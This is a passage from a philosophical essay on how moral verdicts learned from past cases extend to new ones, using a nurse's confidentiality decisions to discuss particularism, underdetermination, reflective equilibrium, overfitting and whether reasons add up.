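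Restricted particularism would give the nurse a clear basis for new verdicts. If she shares her colleagues' responses, her own considered response to the brother's call is good evidence of theirs. That helps if she wants the verdict her hospital would endorse, but it supports the correct verdict only if correctness depends on the responses of people like her, as Lewis's theory implies. Staff who all cared too little about relatives would agree about the brother just as readily.

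### Having a pattern and having a theory

Even if right acts share a descriptive pattern, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue, the nurse need not have a theory. Most people can tell that a sentence in their own language is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. In the same way, she could respond reliably to a moral pattern that she could not describe. The argument therefore counts against shapelessness but not against the cautious particularism that Dancy thinks most defensible.

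Her inability to state a pattern also does not show that there is none. Väyrynen distinguishes two claims. The weaker is that no descriptive pattern is part of the meaning of a word such as "cruel". The stronger is that cruel acts have no such pattern at all, so that even a full moral inquiry would not find one. He finds no direct argument for the stronger claim in the literature, and notes that McDowell aimed only to remove a prejudice against it.

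Väyrynen also doubts that the examples reveal anything special about morality. Someone who lacked the concept of cruelty, but knew that three acts were cruel and three were not, might well misjudge the next three. But someone without the concept of pain might have the same trouble with "painful", and philosophers have found it notoriously hard to define even "horse" or "red" in independent terms. He concludes that the examples suggest at most that we cannot reduce some concepts to others. That leaves room for moral principles, including ones that use moral words.

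### From old cases straight to new ones

Gilbert Harman thought that someone can be justified in accepting a particular moral judgment that does not rest on any general principle, even a tacit one that she could not put into words. He based this on a form of inference that statisticians call *transduction*, which goes from old cases to particular new cases without first inferring a general rule.

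The term comes from Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, the mathematics behind much of machine learning. A learner who needs verdicts on only a few new cases does not have to find a rule for every possible case. She can also use information about which new cases have come up, even before she knows the right verdict on any of them.

Suppose a nurse rates callers from 0 to 10 by how much their own health is at stake. She has learned to refuse a caller rated 2 and to tell a caller rated 8. A new caller rates 5.5, and she assumes that the boundary between the two verdicts falls in the widest gap between cases.

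| Other new callers | Widest gap | Verdict on the caller at 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 5.5 to 8 | Refuse |
| 6 and 7 | 2 to 5.5 | Tell |

Her learned verdicts are the same in both rows, but her verdict on this caller changes with who else has phoned, so she is not applying a rule she fixed in advance. The other callers could affect what she has reason to *believe* about whether it is right to tell this one, though it would be strange if they affected whether it is right. The method is sensible only if cases that call for the same verdict tend to cluster.

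According to Harman, learning theory shows that transduction can be more effective than methods that first infer a general rule, and so can be reasonable. *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 2013) describes a method that also measures the evidence for each prediction. In a simplified version, the nurse has 19 cases with correct verdicts and one new case. She tries the verdict "refuse" on the new case, then scores how badly each of the 20 cases fits with the rest. If all the cases come independently from the same source, the new case with its correct verdict is no more likely than any other to be the worst fit, so the chance that it is the worst is at most 1 in 20. If she rejects "refuse" whenever it makes the new case the worst fit of all, she will reject a correct verdict at most 5 per cent of the time.

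She never has to state a general rule, but she needs a way to score how well cases fit together. A poor scoring method would not raise the 5 per cent limit, but it would seldom let her reject a wrong verdict.

The guarantee depends on Gammerman and colleagues' assumption that a single probability distribution generates all the cases independently. Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni write in *Statistical Learning Theory as a Framework for the Philosophy of Induction* that learning theory in general assumes one unknown distribution characterises both the data and the new cases. The nurse's lessons do not meet this condition if her seniors picked standard cases to teach her with. Even where the condition holds, the 5 per cent is an average. If hereditary illness comes up in one call in fifty, she could be wrong about every such call and stay within the limit.

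Harman considered it a difficult empirical question whether people actually reason by transduction. Someone who silently infers a rule and applies it may give the same verdicts as someone who goes straight from case to case, and both may be unable to report how they reached them. An experimenter could test whether people's verdicts change depending on which other unjudged cases they see, as in the table. Thagard, in *Inference to the Best Inductive Practices*, agrees with Harman and Kulkarni that learning theory matters to philosophy, but disputes some of their conclusions about psychology.

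### Trusting a judge without principles

Even if the nurse can judge well without principles, other people have to rely on her. Hooker thinks particularists would be hard to rely on. In his example, you and Patty are farmers. She asks you to help get her crop in now, and promises to help with yours next month. Without the deal, you would both go bankrupt. You cannot sue her or damage her reputation if she breaks her word, and you know nothing about her except that she is a sincere particularist who always does what she thinks is right.

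Gerry offers you the same deal. He believes that breaking a promise always counts against an act, unless the promise was immoral or someone obtained it by force or deception. He would break his promise to you to save the life or limb of a relative or friend. You cannot be sure how great the danger would have to be, but you know roughly what could lead him to break it. With Patty, any fact might cancel the promise. Hooker concludes that you should make the deal with Gerry.

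Hooker claims that if two moral views are otherwise equally plausible, we should prefer the one that allows strangers to trust each other. He does not assume that Patty would make more moral mistakes. Somebody who kept every promise, whatever the consequences, would be more predictable than Gerry, but he thinks such a person would sometimes act wrongly.

Dancy replies that people can judge case by case "in a way that would enable us to predict" what they will do. Hooker's example is persuasive largely because it leaves out everything we normally know about one another. Patty thinks promises might not always count, but she may also think they nearly always do, and you could predict her behaviour better from ten years of kept promises than from her philosophy. Hooker admits that some of his most dependable friends call themselves particularists. He suggests that they may be following general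 principles without realising it, but he could say that about any reliable particularist, which makes his view difficult to test.

The objection is stronger in a hospital, where patients confide in nurses they have never met. A particularist could accept a rule of confidentiality there, since a good nurse would take patients' reliance on the rule into account. But the nurse would still have to decide when something else mattered more, and she might be too ready to find an exception that suited her. Dancy's remedy for such self-deception is to look again, as hard as one can, at the reasons in the case, which his critics find unrealistic.

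According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much of the research comparing rules with expert judgment in other fields suggests that rules do better. It is difficult to test whether this holds for morality, because researchers would first have to agree on which verdicts were correct.

If the nurse has judged hundreds of calls, and her verdicts have stood up whenever colleagues examined them, she has some justification for trusting her next verdict, even if she does not know how she reaches it. But her record supports only her verdicts on similar calls, and she cannot say what makes a call similar. An agent with a reasons structure can at least list its assumptions, such as that the time of day never matters, and check whether a new case violates any of them. The philosopher Uri Leibowitz, who is sympathetic to particularism, accepts that moral wisdom may be a skill that fails in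 utterly novel circumstances. The brother's call could be the first on which the nurse's skill fails, and she might feel as sure of her answer as she did on earlier calls.

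## Which theory to extend when several fit the same verdicts

A nurse who no longer trusted her skill might fall back on a theory, but two theories fit her lessons and disagree about the brother. In one, only the patient's consent matters, while in the other, the health of the person asking matters too. More lessons of the same kind would not help, because both theories would fit even a thousand more cases in which nobody who asked without consent had a health interest.

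*Underdetermination* means that several theories fit the same verdicts. The four views of new cases differ on how to handle it. Anyone who extends verdicts with a ranking or a theory of reasons has to choose which one to extend. Someone who follows precedent can leave a new case open, and a particularist hopes to judge it without choosing a theory.

### Rivals that never disagree

According to Dietrich and List, even a complete set of verdicts does not settle which moral theory is true. They compare this with the philosopher W. V. Quine's point that different scientific theories can explain exactly the same observations. Scientific realists reply that at most one of these theories is true. Dietrich and List, like Portmore, take a similar view of moral theories that give the same verdicts for different reasons.

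Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of consequentialism, Kant's ethics and T. M. Scanlon's contractualism reach essentially the same verdicts. Dietrich and List accept that different theories can agree in this way, whether or not Parfit is right about those three.

Their own results give more modest examples. For any theory on which different properties matter in different contexts, there is another that gives all the same verdicts but on which the same properties matter in every context. In the example of the nine acts, one theory might make promise-breaking irrelevant in emergencies. Its counterpart makes saving a life, breaking a promise and being in an emergency relevant in every context, but in an emergency it ranks a rescue that breaks a promise equally with one that keeps it. The two theories give the same verdicts in all 1,022 contexts.

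An agent who cannot decide between theories that give the same verdict in every case still knows what to do. Extension is threatened when theories agree on the learned cases but disagree on others.

Two theories that give the same verdicts when complete can differ in which new cases they cover when an agent has learned only part of them. Ethical egoism, the view that people should pursue their own interests, has two versions in Dietrich and List's framework. The first makes Ann's welfare matter when Ann is choosing, Bob's when Bob is choosing, and so on for everyone. The second makes "the agent's own welfare" matter in every choice. Both give the same verdicts when complete, but someone who has learned only about Ann and Bob has just the first two entries of the first version, and neither entry covers Carol. The second version does cover her, provided that what matters in Ann's and Bob's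 choices also matters in hers.

### Total and average welfare

Total utilitarians rank options by the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarians by welfare per person. If n people exist whatever the agent does, the total is always n times the average, so the option with the highest total also has the highest average. Dietrich and List's formal version of utilitarianism concerns choices among distributions of welfare to a fixed number of people. An agent could learn the correct verdict on every such choice and still not know which theory was true.

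The theories part when the size of the population depends on the choice:

| Option | People | Welfare of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller population | 10 | 8 | 80 | 8 |
| Larger population | 20 | 5 | 100 | 5 |

Total utilitarianism favours the larger population and average utilitarianism the smaller one.

They are also not the only candidates. Suppose a theory ranks populations by

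n^k × average welfare,

where k is some fixed number from 0 to 1. With k = 1 this is the total, and with k = 0 it is the average. For a fixed population, n^k is the same for every option and makes no difference to the ranking. So infinitely many theories fit all the fixed-population verdicts. In the table, the larger population wins if 2^k is greater than 8/5, which means that k must be above about 0.68.

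Philosophers have used judgments about populations of different sizes to choose between the theories. Parfit's best-known argument against the total view is that it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten people with excellent lives, at welfare 100, have a total of 1,000. Two thousand people whose lives are barely worth living, at welfare 1, have a total of 2,000, so the total view ranks the larger population higher. Most people find this very hard to accept.

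The average view has problems too. Suppose ten people live in torment, each at welfare −10. Adding an eleventh person in slightly milder torment, at −8, raises the average to about −9.8, so the average view counts this as an improvement. Parfit pointed out that if the average includes everyone who has ever lived, whether a couple should have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

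These are good arguments, but they rely on new verdicts about the kind of case the agent had not learned, and the old verdicts don't help the agent choose between the theories. The new verdicts may not settle the choice either, since many philosophers reject both theories, and Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of several conditions that most people find hard to deny.

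### Properties made to fit

Anyone free to invent properties can produce rival theories at will. In the extreme case, a theory cites only properties such as being a particular option in a particular context. Dietrich and List build such a theory by making all of these properties relevant in every context and letting "being x in K" weakly outweigh "being y in K" whenever x is permissible in K and y is available there.

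The agent learned to choose a over b in context K₁. The theory fits this verdict by making "being a in K₁" outweigh "being b in K₁". If she had learned the opposite verdict, the opposite comparison would have fitted it equally well. If she then has to choose between a′ and b in a new context, K₂, the relevant properties are "being a′ in K₂" and "being b in K₂", and she has learned nothing about which outweighs the other.

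Other artificial properties do more harm because they imply absurd new verdicts. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic example in the 1950s. Something is *grue* if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The hypothesis that all emeralds are grue therefore fits the evidence, but it implies that any emerald nobody has examined by that date is blue.

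The same trick works on the nurse's lessons. Someone is *consentish* if he asks before midnight tonight and has the patient's consent, or asks later and lacks it. The rule "tell the consentish" fits all her lessons, because everyone she has learned to tell was consentish and everyone she has learned to refuse was not. But if she followed it, from midnight she would give diagnoses to exactly the people who lack consent.

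Goodman's reply to the objection that "grue" is contrived because its definition mentions a date also applies to "consentish". Let *bleen* mean "examined before the date and blue, or otherwise green". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before the date and grue, or otherwise bleen", so for them the definition of *our* word would mention a date. "Green" is therefore simpler than "grue" only in a language that already contains "green".

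### Why some restriction is unavoidable

We can calculate how little the nurse's lessons settle by themselves. Suppose only three features could matter: whether the patient consents, whether the health of the person asking is at stake, and whether that person is a relative.

| Person asking | Patient consents | Own health at stake | Relative | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient | yes | yes | no | Tell |
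| His wife, when he agrees | yes | no | yes | Tell |
| His employer | no | no | no | Refuse |
| His wife, when he does not agree | no | no | yes | Refuse |
| His brother | no | yes | yes | Not learned |

Three yes-or-no features make eight combinations. A rule assigns "tell" or "refuse" to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The four lessons fix the answer for four combinations, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 rules that fit. Eight of these imply that she should tell the brother, and the other eight imply that she should refuse him.

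The other three open combinations also divide the rules equally. So whatever method the nurse uses to fill the four gaps, she will get two right on average across the sixteen rules, the same as if she tossed a coin. The computer scientist David Wolpert proved a general result of this kind in 1996, one of the "no free lunch" theorems. Averaged over every possible rule connecting cases with answers, no learning method does better than any other on unseen cases.

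A learner can still do better than chance, but only by favouring some rules over others before seeing the answers. If the nurse assumes that being a relative never matters, only two of the sixteen rules survive, the two theories she began with. If she assumes instead that each feature can only count in favour of telling, six survive. Either assumption gives her some new verdicts, but none on the brother.

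Dietrich and List compare the choice of admissible properties to the auxiliary hypotheses scientists rely on when they test a theory. When Mercury's orbit did not match Newton's predictions, some nineteenth-century astronomers kept his theory and proposed an extra planet, Vulcan. Someone whose moral theory fails to fit a verdict can similarly keep the theory and add a property to the admissible ones.

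People who avoid theories need a restriction too. Precedents bind later cases only through a list of factors. A judge who relies on trained skill has learned to respond to some differences and ignore others, even if she cannot say which ones.

### Simplicity, difference-making and stated reasons

Dietrich and List's criteria for choosing between theories can all be tried on the nurse's lessons: parsimony, making a difference to choices, and what people say about their reasons.

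Parsimony favors "tell those who have the patient's consent", the only one of the sixteen rules that uses a single feature. By that rule, the nurse should refuse the brother. But the rule may look sufficient only because her seniors never discussed anyone who lacked consent but whose own health was at stake. Its simplicity could reflect the lessons they happened to give rather than anything about right and wrong.

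The number of features a rule uses also depends on the vocabulary, as Goodman's example suggests. Suppose a person is *entitled* if he has the patient's consent or his own health is at stake. The rule "tell the entitled" then also uses one property. Dietrich and List's framework permits such combined properties unless someone restricts the list of properties. Even with a fixed list, a theory can be parsimonious by making few properties relevant in each context, by keeping the same ones relevant in every context, or by comparing as few sets of properties as possible. These aims can conflict, and Dietrich and List do not rank them.

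Statistics offers a respectable argument for preferring simpler theories. Suppose that one of the nurse's seniors once mistakenly gave a patient's diagnosis to the patient's golf partner. A theory that also fits this lesson needs an exception for golf partners, and the nurse would repeat the mistake with the next one. A simpler theory that misses this one lesson would do better. When data contain errors, simpler theories often predict new cases more accurately, as long as the new cases come from the same source as the old ones. The nurse's two theories never disagree about callers like those in her lessons, but the brother is not like them. The statistical argument therefore gives her a good reason to reject the exception for golf partners and almost none to refuse the brother.

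Requiring properties to make a difference does better, but the nurse's lessons don't include the comparison she needs. Dietrich and List intend their formal test only for "diverse" domains, where whenever the agent has a choice between two sets of properties, there is also a choice between the same two sets with any of the option properties removed. The nurse could move closer to a diverse domain by asking about someone outside the family who lacks consent but whose health is at stake, such as a flatmate exposed to a patient's infection. If her seniors would tell the flatmate, she has evidence that health matters.

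She could also ask the seniors why they refused the employer. Dietrich and List suggest that people may know which properties they care about better than they know which features of a situation make them care. If so, the seniors may be reliable when they say they were protecting a confidence, but unreliable about when a confidence would stop mattering to them.

Dietrich and List argue that people's actual reasons matter even if we only want good predictions. An explanation that does not match someone's psychology fits her past choices by coincidence, so it is more likely to fail in new contexts. This gives the nurse a good reason to rely on her seniors' stated reasons if she wants the verdicts her hospital would endorse. If she wants the correct verdicts, the argument helps her only if her seniors were responding to the right reasons. Still, she can examine a stated reason. She can ask whether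 keeping a confidence should ever outweigh a serious danger to somebody else, which she could not do with a bare list of verdicts.

### Natural properties

Another way to exclude "consentish" is to admit only natural properties. Goodman favoured *entrenched* words, meaning those that people have often used to make successful predictions. David Lewis thought that some properties, such as green but not grue, mark real similarities in the world. Dietrich and List leave the standard open, suggesting that we might admit properties that are natural, simple or salient from a human point of view.

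Entrenchment is some evidence in science, because observations can prove predictions wrong, but it is a much weaker guide in ethics. Race and caste were entrenched for centuries as grounds for deciding what people were allowed to do, and they are also salient to people. The drawback of Lewis's standard is that the most natural properties on his account are those of fundamental physics, and consent is only distantly related to them.

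So whoever draws up the list has to make a moral judgment about what could count as a reason. Even if right acts share a pattern that people can learn, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue, the pattern need not be one we find natural. A ban on unnatural properties also would not help with the brother's case, since consent and health are both ordinary things to care about.

### Reflective equilibrium

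If the choice of theory depends partly on moral judgment, it makes sense to use all the moral judgment available. This is the idea behind *reflective equilibrium*. People start with their current views and look for a theory that systematises them. Where the views and the theory conflict, they revise one or the other until they fit together. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) recounts that Goodman proposed the method for justifying rules of inference, and that John Rawls later named it and brought it into ethics.

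The views can be general or about particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls's remark that people have considered judgments "at all levels of generality". The nurse might believe that nobody should come to serious harm just to spare someone else embarrassment, or that patients will not confide in a hospital that makes exceptions. Either belief could give her a reason to prefer one of her two theories, even though both fit her verdicts on cases.

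Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned this loose description into a formal model that a computer can run. An agent has *commitments*, the sentences she accepts, and a *theory*, a consistent set of principles. The model scores them together on three measures:

- *Account* is higher the more closely the theory's implications match her commitments.
- *Systematicity* is higher the fewer principles the theory has and the more they imply.
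- *Faithfulness* is higher the more of her initial commitments she keeps.

The overall score is a weighted sum,

Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness,

with weights that add up to one. The agent chooses the theory that scores best with her commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and continues until nothing changes.

Their main example has seven sentences. One can think of s₁ and s₂ as rival principles and the other five as verdicts. Principle s₁ implies s₃, s₄ and s₅ and rules out s₆, while s₂ implies s₅, s₆ and s₇ and rules out s₄. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

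An agent who begins with s₃, s₄ and s₅ adopts s₁ as her theory. She also comes to reject s₆, on which she had no view before, and so extends her verdicts to a new case. If she begins with s₂ as well, which contradicts s₄, she gives up s₂ and reaches the same result. But if she begins with all five verdicts, there are two equally good results. She can adopt s₁, reject s₆ and drop s₇, or adopt s₂, reject s₄ and drop s₃. In the simulation, random choices determine which of the two she reaches, so the method does not resolve the underdetermination it was meant to deal with.

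The agent who rejects s₆ has no independent evidence against it. She rejects it because her theory rules it out, and the score goes down if she does not accept what her theory implies. Her choice of theory depends heavily on systematicity, which has more than half the weight. In this example, then, the extension results from a preference for systematic theories. The model does not address whether this preference leads to the truth.

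Beisbart and colleagues also ran 500 simulations from random starting commitments. The agent ended in a state with the highest possible score in 95 per cent of them, and in 75 per cent of those the theory implied all of her commitments and nothing else, which they call a full equilibrium. When they varied the weights instead, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent. These results are encouraging evidence that the procedure reaches its own target.

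Results were less clear when Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, later simulated the original model and three variants under a wide range of conditions. The models' behaviour depended so heavily on details such as the weights and the number of sentences that they drew no general conclusion about how well the models perform. *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*, an appendix to their report, contains a proof that in some variants every best-scoring state is a full equilibrium if account has more weight than faithfulness. An agent's chance of reaching perfect coherence can therefore depend on how someone chooses to set the weights. Using a separate model, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, found that even when every member of a community was sure to reach an equilibrium, the community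 rarely settled on a small number of equilibria.

Reflective equilibrium can give the nurse a reason to expect correct verdicts, but only if most of her starting judgments are right and her errors are not all biased in the same direction, since a consistent racist could also reach an equilibrium. Supporters of *wide* reflective equilibrium add background theories, such as accounts of how people form their moral views. These can help, because discovering that a judgment arose from self-interest is a reason to doubt it, however well it coheres with the rest.

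### Fitting mistaken judgments

A moral theorist who fits every judgment about cases will also fit the wrong ones. Statisticians call this *overfitting*, which happens when a theory has so many adjustable parts that it follows the errors in the data as well as the facts. The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks his colleagues do this regularly. His *Précis of Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* traces part of the problem to heuristics, the quick and easy ways of answering questions that philosophers use to judge real or imaginary cases.

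Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, begins with a simple reading of Karl Popper, on which a single counterexample refutes a general theory, but no number of fitting instances can verify it, since the next one may be a counterexample. However, a heuristic can make a false verdict look like a counterexample. Someone who trusts the verdict will then abandon a true theory or add an exception it does not need.

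Powers, in *Moral Overfitting*, applies the warning to ethics and uses Kant as an example. Kant held that we must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means, a principle that does not distinguish between men and women. He also accepted the superiority of husbands over wives, as most people around him did. One could make the principle fit that judgment by adding a clause about husbands. Powers does not claim that Kant reasoned this way, but points out that if someone did, the one bad verdict would lead to many more, because the amended theory would also imply that unequal pay and inequality in public life are acceptable.

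Makin draws the opposite lesson from testing theories against cases. He thinks we are generally right to reject any principle that conflicts with a verdict we hold strongly before theorising. Philosophers often treat a principle as confirmed because it matches most of our intuitions, and then use it to overturn the rest, which Makin thinks mistakes moral intuitions for something like empirical evidence. He is right that a good fit with other cases is a weak ground for giving up a firm conviction. But his advice would have protected the conviction, once very firmly held by many people, that husbands should rule their wives. It seems better to doubt a verdict when a theory conflicts with it, and then look for a separate reason to think it mistaken, such as that it suited the people who made it.

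Scientists guard against overfitting by setting some data aside and testing the finished model on them. The nurse could try this with her lessons. If she sets aside the one about the wife who has her husband's consent, the test eliminates the rule "tell only those whose own health is at stake", which fits the other three lessons but gives the wrong verdict about the wife. But both of her original theories pass the test whichever lesson she sets aside. Powers has wider doubts about using the method in ethics. It is unclear which judgments to set aside and whether we have enough good ones to spare, and we often cannot tell whether a theory's surprising prediction about a hard case is wrong.

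Powers suggests being more selective about the cases instead, preferring to revise theories in response to cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. "Harming one person to save many" generates both the runaway trolley that a bystander can divert and the man on the footbridge. It does not so easily generate one of Frances Kamm's cases, in which a tractor is also heading for the five people the trolley threatens and will stop only if the diverted trolley hits someone. If a theory gives a strange result in that case, we might leave the theory unchanged.

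This is sensible advice about where our judgments are likely to be unreliable, although a complicated case can still expose a real mistake. It does not count against taking the brother seriously, because his call fits the description "someone asks for a patient's diagnosis" as easily as the employer's does. Suppose the nurse described his call to several experienced colleagues, and they independently agreed that she should tell him. If she then added the caller's health to her list of reasons, she would be adding something that applies to many callers and that people already recognise as important, unlike an exception for golf partners.

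## Whether what mattered in the old cases still matters in the new ones

Suppose the nurse's colleagues persuade her to tell the brother, and she adopts the rule "tell those who have the patient's consent or whose own health is at stake". Then an epidemic reaches the town. Anyone who shared a bus with an infected patient has their own health at stake, so under her rule she should tell any of them who phones about his diagnosis. The rule still fits every case she has learned. But she adopted it because of a brother who might have inherited a serious illness, and it now covers hundreds of strangers who face a small risk.

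Even the theory that best fits the old verdicts can be trusted in new cases only if what mattered before still matters in the same way and nothing else starts to matter. If the holism of reasons is true, this requirement could fail in almost any new case. Dietrich and List's accuracy theorem states the requirement as exact conditions, but it cannot show that they hold. The old verdicts can all be correct even when the conditions fail, so an agent may not discover the failure by checking its theory against the verdicts it has learned.

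### A circumstance that nobody had met

In the example of the nine acts, the agent's three verdicts all concern daytime acts in ordinary times. Suppose promises stop counting in an emergency, so that all rescues are then equally good. The three verdicts are still correct, because none is about an emergency.

The courageous extension copies them to emergencies anyway. It covers 49 emergency menus that offer acts of types A and B but no others. In each, it permits only the acts of type A, which save a life and keep every promise, although acts of type B are now permissible too. So 49 of its 294 verdicts are wrong. The widest version makes the same mistake in these menus and in the 343 emergency menus that offer all three types, so 392 of its 1,022 verdicts are wrong. All the mistakes are in emergencies, where the widest version is wrong in about 77 per cent of contexts.

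Dietrich and List describe the same problem in predicting choices. If nobody has seen a person choose when luxury goods were on offer, no explanation of her past choices can show whether luxury goods change what she cares about. Similarly, her choice of moisturiser over sunscreen on a cloudy day is no evidence about whether she cares about ultraviolet light on a sunny one.

They distinguish this from the problem of having too few observations. With fewer observed contexts, it is easier for some reasons structure to fit them, so a good fit is weaker evidence. They suggest that a sizeable random sample of contexts would be good evidence. In the nine-act example, the effect of emergencies on promises shows up in 392 of the 1,022 contexts. A random sample of three contexts would include none of these about 23 per cent of the time, and a sample of ten less than 1 per cent of the time.

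People learn morality from situations as they come up, not from a random sample of possible sets of options, and some kinds of situation are rare. If one situation in a hundred is an emergency, someone who learns from a hundred situations still has about a 37 per cent chance of never meeting an emergency. Her lessons could be representative of daily life and still leave her unprepared for emergencies, when a mistake would matter most.

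### Properties that never varied

An agent can also go wrong without meeting any new circumstance, if a property that matters was the same in every case it learned from. None of the agent's three verdicts involves a night-time act. Suppose the order of the types stays the same, but a night-time rescue is permissible only when no daytime rescue of the same type is available, because night-time rescues endanger the rescuers.

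The semi-courageous extension ignores the hour, so it is wrong whenever the available acts of the best type include both a daytime and a night-time act. For each pair of types, there are 3 ways to pick such a mixture from the better type and 7 ways to pick acts from the other, which gives 3 × 7 = 21 wrong verdicts. The three pairs together give 63 wrong verdicts out of 147.

The table compares the two failures, supposing that only one of them happens at a time.

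| Extension | Contexts covered | Wrong if promises stop counting in emergencies | Wrong if night-time rescues are worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Semi-courageous | 147 | 0 | 63 |
| Courageous | 294 | 49 | 126 |
| Widest | 1,022 | 392 | 432 |

The cautious extension avoids both failures because it copies a verdict only to contexts that match the original in every admissible property. The semi-courageous extension avoids the failure about emergencies only because it yields no verdict on any emergency.

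Sometimes a property varies across the learned cases, but only together with another property. Suppose every act that broke a promise in those cases also saved a life. The agent then knows that breaking a promise makes a rescue worse, but not how it affects an act that saves nobody.

We can sometimes separate the two properties by finding or inventing a case that has one without the other, but not always. Dietrich and List mention contexts that offer only expensive options. Such a context cannot include a cheap option, so we cannot learn from choices made there what being expensive contributes. In ethics, nobody can kill without causing a death, so no case shows what killing would contribute on its own.

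### Whether reasons add up

Suppose a new type of act, D, breaks a promise and saves no one. The agent has no verdict on D, but if its weighing relation is separable, it can remove "saves a life" from both sides of its comparison between A and B and rank D below C. The relation must also compare the two sets that remain. It always will if it is *complete*, meaning that of any two sets of properties, at least one weakly outweighs the other. In Dietrich and List's exact definition, a relation is separable if, for any comparable sets S and S′, and any set T that shares no property with either,

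S ⊵ S′ if and only if S ∪ T ⊵ S′ ∪ T,

provided that the two larger sets are comparable too.

The best-known separable relations are *additive*. They give each property a fixed positive or negative weight and compare the totals. A weight of 3 for saving a life and −1 for breaking a promise fits all three learned verdicts. But a different rule fits them too. It gives saving a life a value of 3 and any other act a value of 0, then multiplies an act's value by two-thirds if it breaks a promise.

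| Type | Saves a life | Breaks a promise | Adding | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | 3 | 3 |
| B | yes | yes | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 × ⅔ = 2 |
| C | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| D | no | yes | −1 | 0 × ⅔ = 0 |

Under the second rule, C and D tie, so breaking a promise for no benefit would be permissible. Almost everyone would reject this, but because of what they already think about promises, not because of anything in the agent's three verdicts.

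In *The additive fallacy* (1988), the philosopher Shelly Kagan attacked the assumption that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of its features, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. In one objection, he asks why we should add these effects rather than multiply them or use some other function. Another concerns how philosophers use pairs of cases to isolate a single factor.

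The philosopher James Rachels devised the most famous pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones goes to the bathroom intending to do the same, but finds that his cousin has slipped and hit his head, and stands by while the boy drowns. Jones seems no better than Smith, even though Smith kills and Jones only lets his cousin die. Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

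Kagan replies that another pair, just as carefully matched, could support the opposite conclusion. One such pair comes from the philosopher Philippa Foot. In both cases, a driver is hurrying to save five people from drowning. In the first, he passes someone who will die unless he stops. In the second, someone is trapped on the only road, and he can reach the five only by running that person over. Most people think he may drive on in the first case but not in the second.

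If reasons add up, no weights fit the verdicts on both pairs. Let k be the weight of killing, l the weight of letting die, x the combined weight of everything else in the bathroom, and y the combined weight of everything else on the road. Treating Smith and Jones as equally bad requires x + k = x + l, so k = l. Treating running someone over as worse than driving past requires y + k < y + l, so k < l. The verdicts are also incompatible with separability, because switching between killing and letting die makes no difference in the bathroom but a large difference on the road.

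Rachels could answer that the verdict about the driver is mistaken. In *Killing and Starving to Death* (1979), he accepts that if killing and letting die are equivalent, some of our intuitions about cases are wrong and we must reject them. Someone else might keep the verdict about the driver and say that Smith is slightly worse than Jones, but that both are so wicked that we hardly notice the difference. Both answers preserve the assumption that moral factors add up, but each gives up a judgment that many people hold firmly, and neither pair of cases supports the assumption.

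The philosopher Frances Kamm draws a more general lesson, that a factor can have different effects in different contexts. She calls this the "principle of contextual interaction". On this view, a pair of cases shows what a factor does alongside the other factors in those cases, and it may not have the same effect in other cases.

One reply is that an apparent interaction may come from a property missing from the list. In Dietrich and List's example, the options are curing one young person, helping 10,000 people or slightly helping billions. Slightly helping billions is the best option until the cure is also available, which looks like an interaction between the options. But once the theory includes disrespect as a relevant property, adding disrespect to both sides of a comparison never reverses the result. Dietrich and List note that Voorhoeve attributes this kind of move to Kamm herself.

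The same method might work for the driver. Smith and Jones both want the boy dead, while the driver wants nobody dead. If "kills someone he does not want dead" counts as a single property with its own weight, the two pairs no longer conflict. But every such combination needs its own evidence. With ten properties that add up, an agent has ten weights to learn. If the properties can interact in any way, it has to evaluate 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and its verdicts on some may not help it judge the others. Separability lets an agent judge many new combinations from a few verdicts, so an agent that relies on it needs some grounds for thinking that these particular reasons do not interact.

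### Principles that agreed until now

The nurse's lessons are consistent with two principles, that she should keep patients' confidences and that she should protect people from serious harm. When the employer phoned, she could follow both by refusing him, because that broke no confidence and put nobody in danger. She could go on for years without having to rank the two principles, but she has to rank them when the brother calls.

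She can at least try to weigh one against the other. In worse cases, two principles that seem to hold without exception turn out to contradict each other. One, which economists call the *strong Pareto* principle, is that a change is an improvement if it is better for someone and worse for no one. The other, *anonymity*, is that rearranging who has which level of welfare makes no difference to how good a situation is.

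With finitely many people, the two principles never conflict. A rearrangement leaves total welfare the same, while a change that benefits someone and harms no one increases it, so no change can be both. Someone who studied only finite populations could therefore have every reason to accept both principles.

Now suppose there are infinitely many people, as in economic models of all future generations with no last one. Their welfare levels are

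1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

Raise the second person from 0 to 1, and leave everyone else alone:

1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

The Pareto principle implies that the second situation is better. But the second situation is also a rearrangement of the first. The first person keeps the same level. The second person gets the level that the third had, and from the third person on, each odd-numbered person gets the level that the next odd-numbered person had. From the fourth person on, each even-numbered person gets the level that the previous even-numbered person had. This uses every original level exactly once and produces the second sequence. Anonymity therefore implies that the two situations are equally good.

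Neither total nor average utilitarianism can rank the outcome after the change as better. Total welfare is infinite before and after, and average welfare over longer and longer stretches of the sequence approaches ½ in both cases.

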